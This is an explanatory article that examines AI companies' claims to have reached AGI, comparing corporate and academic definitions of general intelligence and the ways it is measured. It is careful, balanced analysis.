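# Criticism of AI companies' AGI claims, and the case that useful AI does not need AGI

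## Four claims that are often made together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, human-level ability, and several AI companies, including OpenAI, have made building one their stated goal. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he closed the briefing by welcoming them to the new era. Researchers disputed the claim within days. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

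People who doubt an announcement like Brockman's often go further than saying he is wrong. They add that AGI is nowhere on the horizon, that AI is useful anyway, and that most users need a good tool for a particular job. Said in one breath, this sounds like a single position. It is better to treat it as four claims:

1. No existing system is AGI.
2. No system will be AGI in the near term (say, within about five years).
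3. AI that falls short of AGI is already useful.
4. Purpose-built tools, meaning systems designed, trained or restricted for one task or one field, meet most needs.

Evidence for one of these claims is mostly not evidence for the others. If Astra fails a test, that is a reason to think Astra is not AGI, but it does not show what a model released in 2029 will do. Even a good forecast about 2029 does not help a hospital decide this year whether to buy a program that reads X-rays.

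Two of the claims imply others. If no system will be AGI within five years, then no system is AGI now. If purpose-built AI tools already meet most needs, then some AI short of AGI is useful. Neither inference works in reverse. Apart from these two links, people can and do accept or reject each claim without taking a view on the rest.

### The working vocabulary

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Astra. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting words is a broader task than playing chess. Doing it well, he says, takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world,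 and once a model has language, there is no fixed list of things people can ask it to do. He limits the point to LLMs. In humans, brain damage can take away speech and leave mathematics, chess and music intact, but nobody can cleanly separate an LLM's linguistic abilities from its reasoning.

An LLM can therefore serve as a general-purpose model, meaning that people can instruct one trained model to do many unrelated tasks. It becomes an agent when it uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. For example, a chatbot might recommend a tennis court, but in OpenAI's launch video, Astra booked one while also searching for food, formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game.

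Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They always run the model inside a harness, software that controls the model's input, memory and available actions. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move and 99.9% with one that kept it. The model was the same in both runs, as Business Standard notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

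### How the claims come apart

Someone can agree that there is no AGI today and still reject the claim that there is none on the horizon, as Demis Hassabis and Ben Goertzel do. Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, has a demanding standard (a system must have the full cognitive range of the human brain) and is still working towards it. But he told Mint, in *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, that he expects AGI within two to three years. Earlier the same year he had said three to five. Goertzel, a researcher who helped found AGI as a field, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He nevertheless gives 2029 as his date for AGI in Shapira's interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

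Others think AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote after the launch that "AGI has arrived." In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had already argued that the LLMs of the day qualified, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Readers can examine and reject that argument, whereas Huang offered neither evidence nor definitions, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, likewise objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

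People who claim that AGI is far off often cite evidence for a different claim. In Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that merely scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. The same article cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Both statements are about a method and give no date, so one could accept them and still expect AGI by 2029 through some other method. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt did address timing in the article, saying that computers would need a long while to match human intelligence, if they ever did. All these statements date from March 2025, well before the systems now in dispute, so they are better evidence of what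 the position is than of whether it is right.

The claim that AI is useful is also separate from the others. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on spoken dialogue systems in the 1990s and remembers with some embarrassment the promises his field made then, thinks that people oversell LLMs but that LLMs have already begun to change how people work, learn and build software. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), he also describes an experiment relevant to purpose-built tools. He asked a single agent, and then several teams of agents with different specialities, to plan a trip. They had to understand the request, search for flights and hotels, keep to the budget and dates, and produce a coherent itinerary. With equal computing power, the single agent did as well as the teams.

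This is limited evidence against specialisation. Pieraccini has not yet published the details, he tried one kind of task, and specialists of this sort typically differ in their prompts and tools, which is a weaker kind of specialisation than training a separate system for the job. But he also found that a few lines of ordinary code were cheaper, faster and more accurate than any language model for small tasks, such as checking that a date falls within a range or that a booking code is valid. The best travel planner might then be a general model that calls on narrow tools, and it is not obvious which side of the argument that supports.

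The date of AGI has little to do with whether a narrow tool or a general-purpose model suits a job better. If Hassabis is right and AGI arrives in 2029, warehouses will still need to read barcodes, and the cheap scanners that do it today will still work. If AGI is fifty years away, an office with two hundred small, dissimilar chores may still do better with one general-purpose model than with two hundred separate programs, even if the model is nowhere near human level at most of them.

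People also confuse narrow models with cheap ones. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, reported that low-cost models intelligent enough for the purpose, such as DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Gemini Flash 3.8, were surging in popularity just as Astra came out. If so, that is some evidence that many buyers do not need the most capable system on the market, but not that they need purpose-built tools, since all three models are general-purpose.

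### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and automated armies would set off an uncontrollable arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. He added that such a system did not have to be conscious, as long as it could replace people in the work. The phrase attracted almost no notice.

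The researchers who spread the term arrived at it separately. In about 2002, as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI." Goertzel thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI as well, as he explained in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), also places Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the discussion. It adds that around 2005 a stranger said in an online forum that he had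 used the term in 1997. The stranger was Gubrud, who had in fact used it that year.

Goertzel decided against "strong AI," the nearest alternative, because its opposite, "weak AI," seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of Deep Blue, a very strong chess player. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He was not entirely happy with "general" either. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

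Companies then adopted the term. Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, who gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010. According to a profile carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, Hassabis hesitated before saying that he meant to build AGI. OpenAI wrote the term into its charter in 2018, and for some years declaring that AGI had arrived would have had legal consequences under its contract with Microsoft. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term."

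### Breadth, level, reliability and autonomy

One problem with the definition is that "general intelligence" combines several qualities that a system can have in quite different amounts. Two of these are level, meaning how well a system performs compared with people, and breadth, meaning the range of tasks it can take on. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Goertzel made the same distinction in a conference paper that formally defined the generality of intelligence separately from its degree.

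People have recently begun to merge the two again. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who speak of AGI now mean superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. That is a much higher standard than Legg's phrase suggests, and people who have it in mind can easily deny that AGI exists.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds at the tasks it is able to do. Researchers sometimes measure this with a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The Huxiu commentary cites a frontier model with a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, at 80%. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a first draft that someone will review, but not for payroll.

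Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing each step. OpenAI's charter requires a good deal of it, since AGI there means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A comparison that OpenAI published suggests that how long an agent runs without interruption is too simple a measure of autonomy. The company gave two models the same job, to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. The newer one, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. By running time the older model was more autonomous, but most people would rather delegate the job to Astra.

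A thermostat has autonomy and reliability but almost no breadth, so these qualities don't necessarily occur together, and a definition of AGI has to state how much of each it requires. Brockman and Walsh disagree partly about these requirements. *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (R&D World, 2026) reports that some months before the launch, Brockman told an interviewer he expected AGI to be "jagged," expert at some things and poor at others, with a minimum level of ability high enough to cover almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Walsh doubts that Astra has "matched all human cognitive capabilities." If he finds his eight-year-old's task, he will refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but Brockman could accept the example and reply that he never promised an AGI without gaps.

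Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks the problem is more basic. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans," and in comments to Information Age she asked which humans are meant, at what, under what conditions, and with which tools and memory. The phrase doesn't specify the level, breadth, reliability or harness that these questions are about. She concludes that nobody can yet show that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. For the same reason, sceptics can't establish that no existing system is AGI without first saying what would count.

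## How AI companies define AGI

Johnson complains that nobody has a stable definition to judge Astra against. The companies building these systems have described what they mean by AGI, but their descriptions differ a good deal, and OpenAI alone has used at least three. This makes it hard to judge the companies by their own definitions.

### The wordings

The oldest of these definitions is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project had compatible values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whoever decides what counts as AGI therefore also decides when OpenAI has to keep this promise.

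The looser phrase that Johnson questioned, "generally smarter than humans," comes from OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a web page that was online in 2024. The phrase drops the charter's references to work and autonomy. In spring 2026, Brockman described a "jagged" AGI that can handle almost any intellectual task on a computer. His description leaves out physical work, which the charter does not exclude, and openly allows gaps in ability.

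Hassabis sets a higher bar, the whole range of human cognition. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 and must then work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is specific, but it fits his definition poorly, because hardly any human could pass it and a system that did might still be very bad at everyday tasks such as arranging a meeting. An outsider would also struggle to run the test, because it requires training a new model from scratch on old texts.

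Hassabis's list of what current systems lack is more helpful. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he told an interviewer in April that they do not learn continually from experience, have weak memory, and still make basic mistakes in reasoning. He will not call them AGI until they are more consistent. Others sometimes set a higher bar. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast featuring Hassabis introduced AGI as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything," which is close to superintelligence.

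Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI." He has also used "country of geniuses in a data center," as Kowatek's *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* reported from Davos in January 2025. Surpassing almost everyone at almost everything is much harder than outperforming "humans" at "most" work, so the change of name does not set a lower standard.

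Nvidia's Jensen Huang has used two definitions of AGI. In 2023 he said it would be software able to pass tests of roughly normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years, according to iWired News' *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI is here* (2026). The second definition came from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked him in March 2026 how far away an AI was that could "essentially do your job," meaning start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

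Huang pointed out that Fridman had specified a business worth a billion dollars but had not said it must last forever. He said an agent might write a small app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before the business folded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman had first asked whether AI could do Huang's job, which is building and running Nvidia. Huang had therefore said no to that question and yes only to the billion dollars.

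Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, attributes the billion-dollar test to Huang, but the transcript does not support this. She also points out that he did not mention the test in September, when he announced that AGI had arrived. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that the test remains "a hypothetical" until someone builds such a business with an AI model, or an agent builds one alone.

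Microsoft and Meta now talk about superintelligence instead of AGI. In November 2025 Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue "humanist superintelligence," which Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* describes as advanced capabilities built to serve people and humanity. This description gives a purpose but no level of ability. Meta's annual report of January 2026 defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, without specifying which humans or which tasks.

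Amazon offers even less, because its 2026 annual report contains no definition of AGI that shareholders could hold it to. Caporal, in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, describes a count of AGI-related terms, including "superintelligence," in American company filings up to mid-October 2026. Of 515 large companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used any of the AGI terms about its own business.

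Here are the definitions side by side. A dash means that the wording leaves the matter open.

| Company, speaker or document, date | Breadth | Level | Reliability | Autonomy | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Above humans | — | High | Partly, after fixing what the words mean |
| OpenAI, web page, online in 2024 | "Generally" | Above humans | — | — | No |
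| OpenAI, Brockman, spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Able to do the task | Uneven ability allowed | — | Partly, by sampling tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis, 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Human | Consistency required | — | Partly, given an agreed list of abilities |
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Almost everything | Above almost all humans | — | — | Partly, given an agreed list of tasks |
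| Nvidia, Huang, 2023 | Whatever the tests cover | Near a normal human | — | — | Yes, once somebody names the tests |
| Nvidia, Huang on Fridman's test, March 2026 | One kind of business | A very successful founder | One brief success is enough | High | Yes, by finding the company |
| Microsoft, Suleyman, November 2025 | — | "Advanced" | — | — | No |
| Meta, annual report, January 2026 | — | Above humans | — | — | No |
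| Amazon, annual report, 2026 | — | — | — | — | Nothing to test |

Of these definitions, only Hassabis's requires consistency. Huang's does not, since a single lucky app that succeeded once and then failed could meet his test of creating a billion-dollar company. That test is the easiest to check, but it has the least to do with general ability.

### The charter, word by word

OpenAI has never withdrawn the charter's definition, so it is the natural one to hold the company to. Commentators disagree about whether this is possible, in large part because they read the definition's wording differently. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by a bot, calls the definition too broad to be falsifiable. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) says, in effect, that one could check it, because it "pointed at payroll."

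"Highly autonomous" could describe any system that finishes a job without someone directing each step, or, more strictly, only one that could hold a job for months and notice for itself what needed doing. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to sit there "babysitting it for three hours." A generous judge might still call that autonomous, though nobody would say the same of an employee who needed that much supervision.

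The charter uses the plural "systems". A thousand purpose-built tools, each better than people at one occupation, might together outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and so satisfy the charter, even if none of them had broad ability. Perhaps each system was meant to cover the whole range, but the wording does not require it.

"Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing the same work faster or more cheaply. By Goertzel's account, Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, so it outperforms him in the second sense but not the first. Whether Astra outperforms humans also depends on which humans are meant, which is Johnson's question. Drafting a contract better than a random adult is easy, since most adults cannot draft one at all, but beating a typical lawyer is harder. The charter does not specify whether the humans can use AI. If they can, Astra alone may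 be unable to beat a lawyer who uses it, because she can always hand in its draft unchanged.

The word "most" is also ambiguous, because it could mean most jobs or most wages. Suppose a town has 100 workers. Sixty earn $30,000 a year each by cooking, cleaning and caring for people, and forty earn $90,000 each by working at computers. An AI system that outperforms only the computer workers covers 40% of the jobs but two-thirds of the wages ($3.6 million of $5.4 million), and wages are a reasonable way to measure economic value.

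Counting tasks gives yet another answer. If each job in the town consists of ten equal tasks, and the system is better than people at eight of them, it outperforms people at 80% of tasks but cannot take over a single job. In the spring, Brockman said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, R&D World reported. If that held across the economy, and if doing a task meant doing it better than a person, the models had already met the charter's threshold of "most". In the same interview he put himself only 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, so he presumably meant something else by the term.

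To illustrate the difference between a task and a job, Huang told Fridman that computer vision became superhuman at studying scans in about 2020, yet the number of radiologists still grew. He explained that their job is to diagnose disease, and studying scans is only part of that work. If he is right, software can outperform people at the central task of a job for years without outperforming them at the whole job.

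"Economically valuable work" also leaves unclear whether physical work counts and which year's economy to use. Brockman's wording excludes physical work, yet roofing is plainly valuable. The year matters because when a machine does a job cheaply, the price of that job tends to fall, and people move into work that machines do badly. The valuable work of 2030 will then lean towards whatever AI still can't do, so the standard will become harder to meet as the systems improve. The same systems might easily meet a standard based on the work people did in 2018.

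The same definition can describe very different systems. If its terms are read leniently, AGI is a collection of systems that complete more than half of ordinary office tasks faster than an average person, under human supervision. If they are read strictly, it is a collection of systems that outperform professionals at whole jobs, without supervision, across most paid work, including physical work such as roofing. Years of progress could separate the two.

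OpenAI has a partial measure of AGI in GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations that it published in September 2025. Using GDPval would at least settle which work counts. But a model gets one attempt at each task, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it could hold a job for months. OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra in the launch announcement or in the system card, its technical safety document. Tech Trenches, which noticed the omission, acknowledges that a high score would not have proved that Astra is AGI and that the missing score does not prove it isn't.

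### Leaders who disown the word and keep using it

Altman has been inconsistent about AGI. In late 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less," which Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, interpreted as a lower standard than OpenAI's earlier talk of elevating humanity. A few weeks later, after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman wrote that it had not and that it would not deploy AGI the next month (Fortune, 2025). His denial makes sense only if AGI is something a company either has or hasn't built.

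By August 2025, Sam Altman was less attached to the term AGI. In a CNBC interview about GPT-5, which Newsio reposted in *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super* (2025), he called it "not a super useful term." Fortune (2025) described a general cooling toward AGI that month. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had predicted in April that AGI was three to five years away, was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

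Altman kept making claims about AGI, though. He told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have gone by and that "we never defined that," as quoted by Windows Central. The field has never agreed on a definition, but OpenAI's charter has one, so the remark is wrong if "we" meant OpenAI. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one," and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

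The "irrelevant marketing term" remark dates from about 1 September 2026, two days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. It deserves some caution because Hermes attributes it to an unnamed podcast. Hermes also lists a Guardian report among its sources.

OpenAI's documents show a similar shift. The charter uses "AGI" twelve times. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes Altman's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, as less about a future AGI and more about the present. OpenAI still uses the term in *Our principles*, where it expects to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

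Anthropic's Dario Amodei told an interviewer that AGI and superintelligence were "totally meaningless" terms that seemed designed to excite people, and that he never uses them in public, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told CNBC in January 2026 that AGI had been a useful concept many years ago and that AI had already passed it by some definitions. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) gives coding as her clearest example. She also said that Claude still cannot do many things that humans can. Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated* quotes her conclusion that the construct is "maybe not wrong, but just outdated."

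Her remarks are consistent only because she says "by some definitions." Huang was less careful and contradicted himself. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless before using it in September to announce an achievement.

"Superintelligence," the term replacing AGI, is no more precise. In October 2026 Altman said that it describes current systems more accurately than "artificial intelligence," but that OpenAI would not become OpenSI because brands are hard to change. A Russian report of his remarks, *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026) ("Altman declined to rename OpenAI as OpenSI"), adds that Elon Musk had announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Donald Trump had also signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in the federal government's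 terminology, so a word for something well beyond AGI may now officially cover systems as simple as spam filters.

On 1 December, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's account of the talk, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), does not mention AGI.

### Whether gradual progress excuses a missing threshold

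The companies have a respectable defence, which is that AGI names a direction and no one will reach it on a particular day. Naming a direction can be useful for recruiting staff or planning research. In January 2026 Dario Amodei rejected the idea of AGI as a single moment and instead described a smooth exponential, with cognitive ability doubling every four to twelve months depending on the measure, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026). Brockman leaned toward the same view at the Astra launch when he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing," as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

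In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI already expected to develop new safety techniques as its models became more powerful, and it expected no single moment at which everything would change.

Altman told CNBC that rapid advances had made AGI harder to define. His explanation has some merit. When OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, no system qualified as AGI under any plausible reading of the term. Now a system can qualify under the looser readings but not the stricter ones, so whether it counts as AGI depends on distinctions that nobody needed then.

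The defence that AGI is only a direction suits Dario Amodei, who does not claim that AGI has arrived. It is much less useful to someone who does. On that view, Brockman can say that OpenAI has gone further than before, but not that it has reached AGI.

More modestly, OpenAI could perhaps say that the AGI era has begun without naming a date, just as a place with five million inhabitants is plainly a city even if nobody can name the day it stopped being a village. That seems fair, and "era" suits gradual change better than Huang's "arrived." But people can recognise the city because they know roughly what separates cities from villages, starting with the number of inhabitants. Anyone who announces AGI should give a comparable figure, or at least say what to count, even if gradual progress makes it reasonable to be vague about the date.

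OpenAI's leaders have since proposed thresholds themselves. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ." Thresholds can be set on a smooth scale like this one, just as speed limits work even though cars accelerate smoothly.

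Perplexity would still make a poor definition of AGI, because it does not measure how reliably a model finishes a long job or how much supervision it needs. This holds even if Agüera y Arcas is right that predicting words well takes wide knowledge of the world. Comparing models with people at predicting text would reveal little about how they compare at work. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They have not said where on the scale that threshold would fall, so their proposal has the same gap that the AGI Society found in the September announcements.

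## How researchers define and measure general intelligence

Researchers have worked on this gap for almost twenty years, and four of their definitions come up repeatedly in arguments about AGI. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, co-wrote the earliest in 2007, and a group of 33 researchers published the latest in October 2025. The definitions measure different things, so a system can do well on one and badly on another.

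### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything in which an agent can act, observe what happens and receive rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. They turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

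- π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple, because a very short program can print it. A long random string usually has no short program.
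- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, and their shortest programs took 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.6 in every environment would score about 0.24, while one that earned the maximum of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.03. This is why Deep Blue does badly on the measure despite playing chess well. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

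Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, and they think an intelligent agent should bet on 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on making decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection matters because different weights could change how agents rank.

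Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Confirming K requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that is still running will ever finish. The score also adds up results from infinitely many environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a usable substitute because the real measure is "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the right answer, but nobody can know how close it is. Even with an exact score, we could not determine whether Astra is AGI, because the formula has no pass mark and no comparison with people.

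### Speed of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, as summarized in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. If two people reach the same standard in Italian, one after three months and the other after three years, they are equally skilled, but by his definition the faster learner is more intelligent. This comparison assumes that neither had a head start, such as already speaking Spanish.

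A researcher applying this definition would give several systems an unfamiliar kind of task and record how much practice each needs to reach a given standard. A language model that scores highly on a law exam may earn little credit, because its training data probably included thousands of similar questions. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version, and Astra has since done far better on the third. Aguilera Briones mentions the standard criticism that a system might be good at these puzzles without being good at learning in general.

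### Level crossed with generality

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates performance from breadth. It defines five levels of performance: emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (in the top 10% of skilled adults), virtuoso (in the top 1%) and superhuman (better than everyone). Systems at each level can be narrow or general. For example, a chess engine that no human can beat is superhuman and narrow.

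"Levels of AGI," a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, classed the leading language models as "emerging AGI." The next level, "competent AGI," was closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it. The paper grades autonomy separately from performance, so a system can move up a level without acting on its own initiative.

As Aguilera Briones notes, Morris and colleagues describe what a suitable set of tests for their scheme would have to look like but do not supply one. Brockman and Walsh could therefore both accept the five levels and still disagree about Astra if they tested it on different tasks.

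### A score over ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It supplies tasks to measure these abilities, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. The tasks cover ten domains taken from the theory, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

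| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities with sample tasks, and a person can grade the answers by hand. Long-term memory storage, for instance, is worth 4 points for learning associations, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A grader might show the system a film and ask a week later what the film's main conflict was. For retrieval, a sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign. He never fought one, so a system that describes his strategy loses points for making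 things up.

The 57% score belongs to a model from 2025 and should not be used as Astra's score. Hendrycks and colleagues expected rapid change, though they thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures for a frontier model from their published table.

The total also depends on which abilities are included and how they are weighted. Psychologists in this tradition list sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and coordination. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight. A language model with full marks for every kind of reasoning and none for movement would score 50% on that scale.

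Tests designed for people may also not measure the same thing when a machine takes them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so researchers can learn a lot about a person from a short test. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which would be an extraordinary combination in an educated adult. Its mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to its other abilities.

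### What an average hides

An office assistant that scored 100% in eight of the ten domains and 0% in the other two, storing long-term memories and auditory processing, would average 80%, the same as an assistant that scored 80% in all ten. But the first assistant could draft an excellent contract on Monday, and by Tuesday it would have forgotten the client and be unable to take her phone call.

Other ways to combine the scores include the minimum, which is the lowest score, and the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. One very low score pulls the geometric mean down sharply, and a single zero makes it zero.

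| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in all ten domains | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% in eight, 10% in two | 82% | 63% | 10% |
| 100% in eight, 0% in two | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total score of 90% could still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that many models already score zero for memory. They compensate by using long inputs or looking things up, which Reynolds regards as faking persistence.

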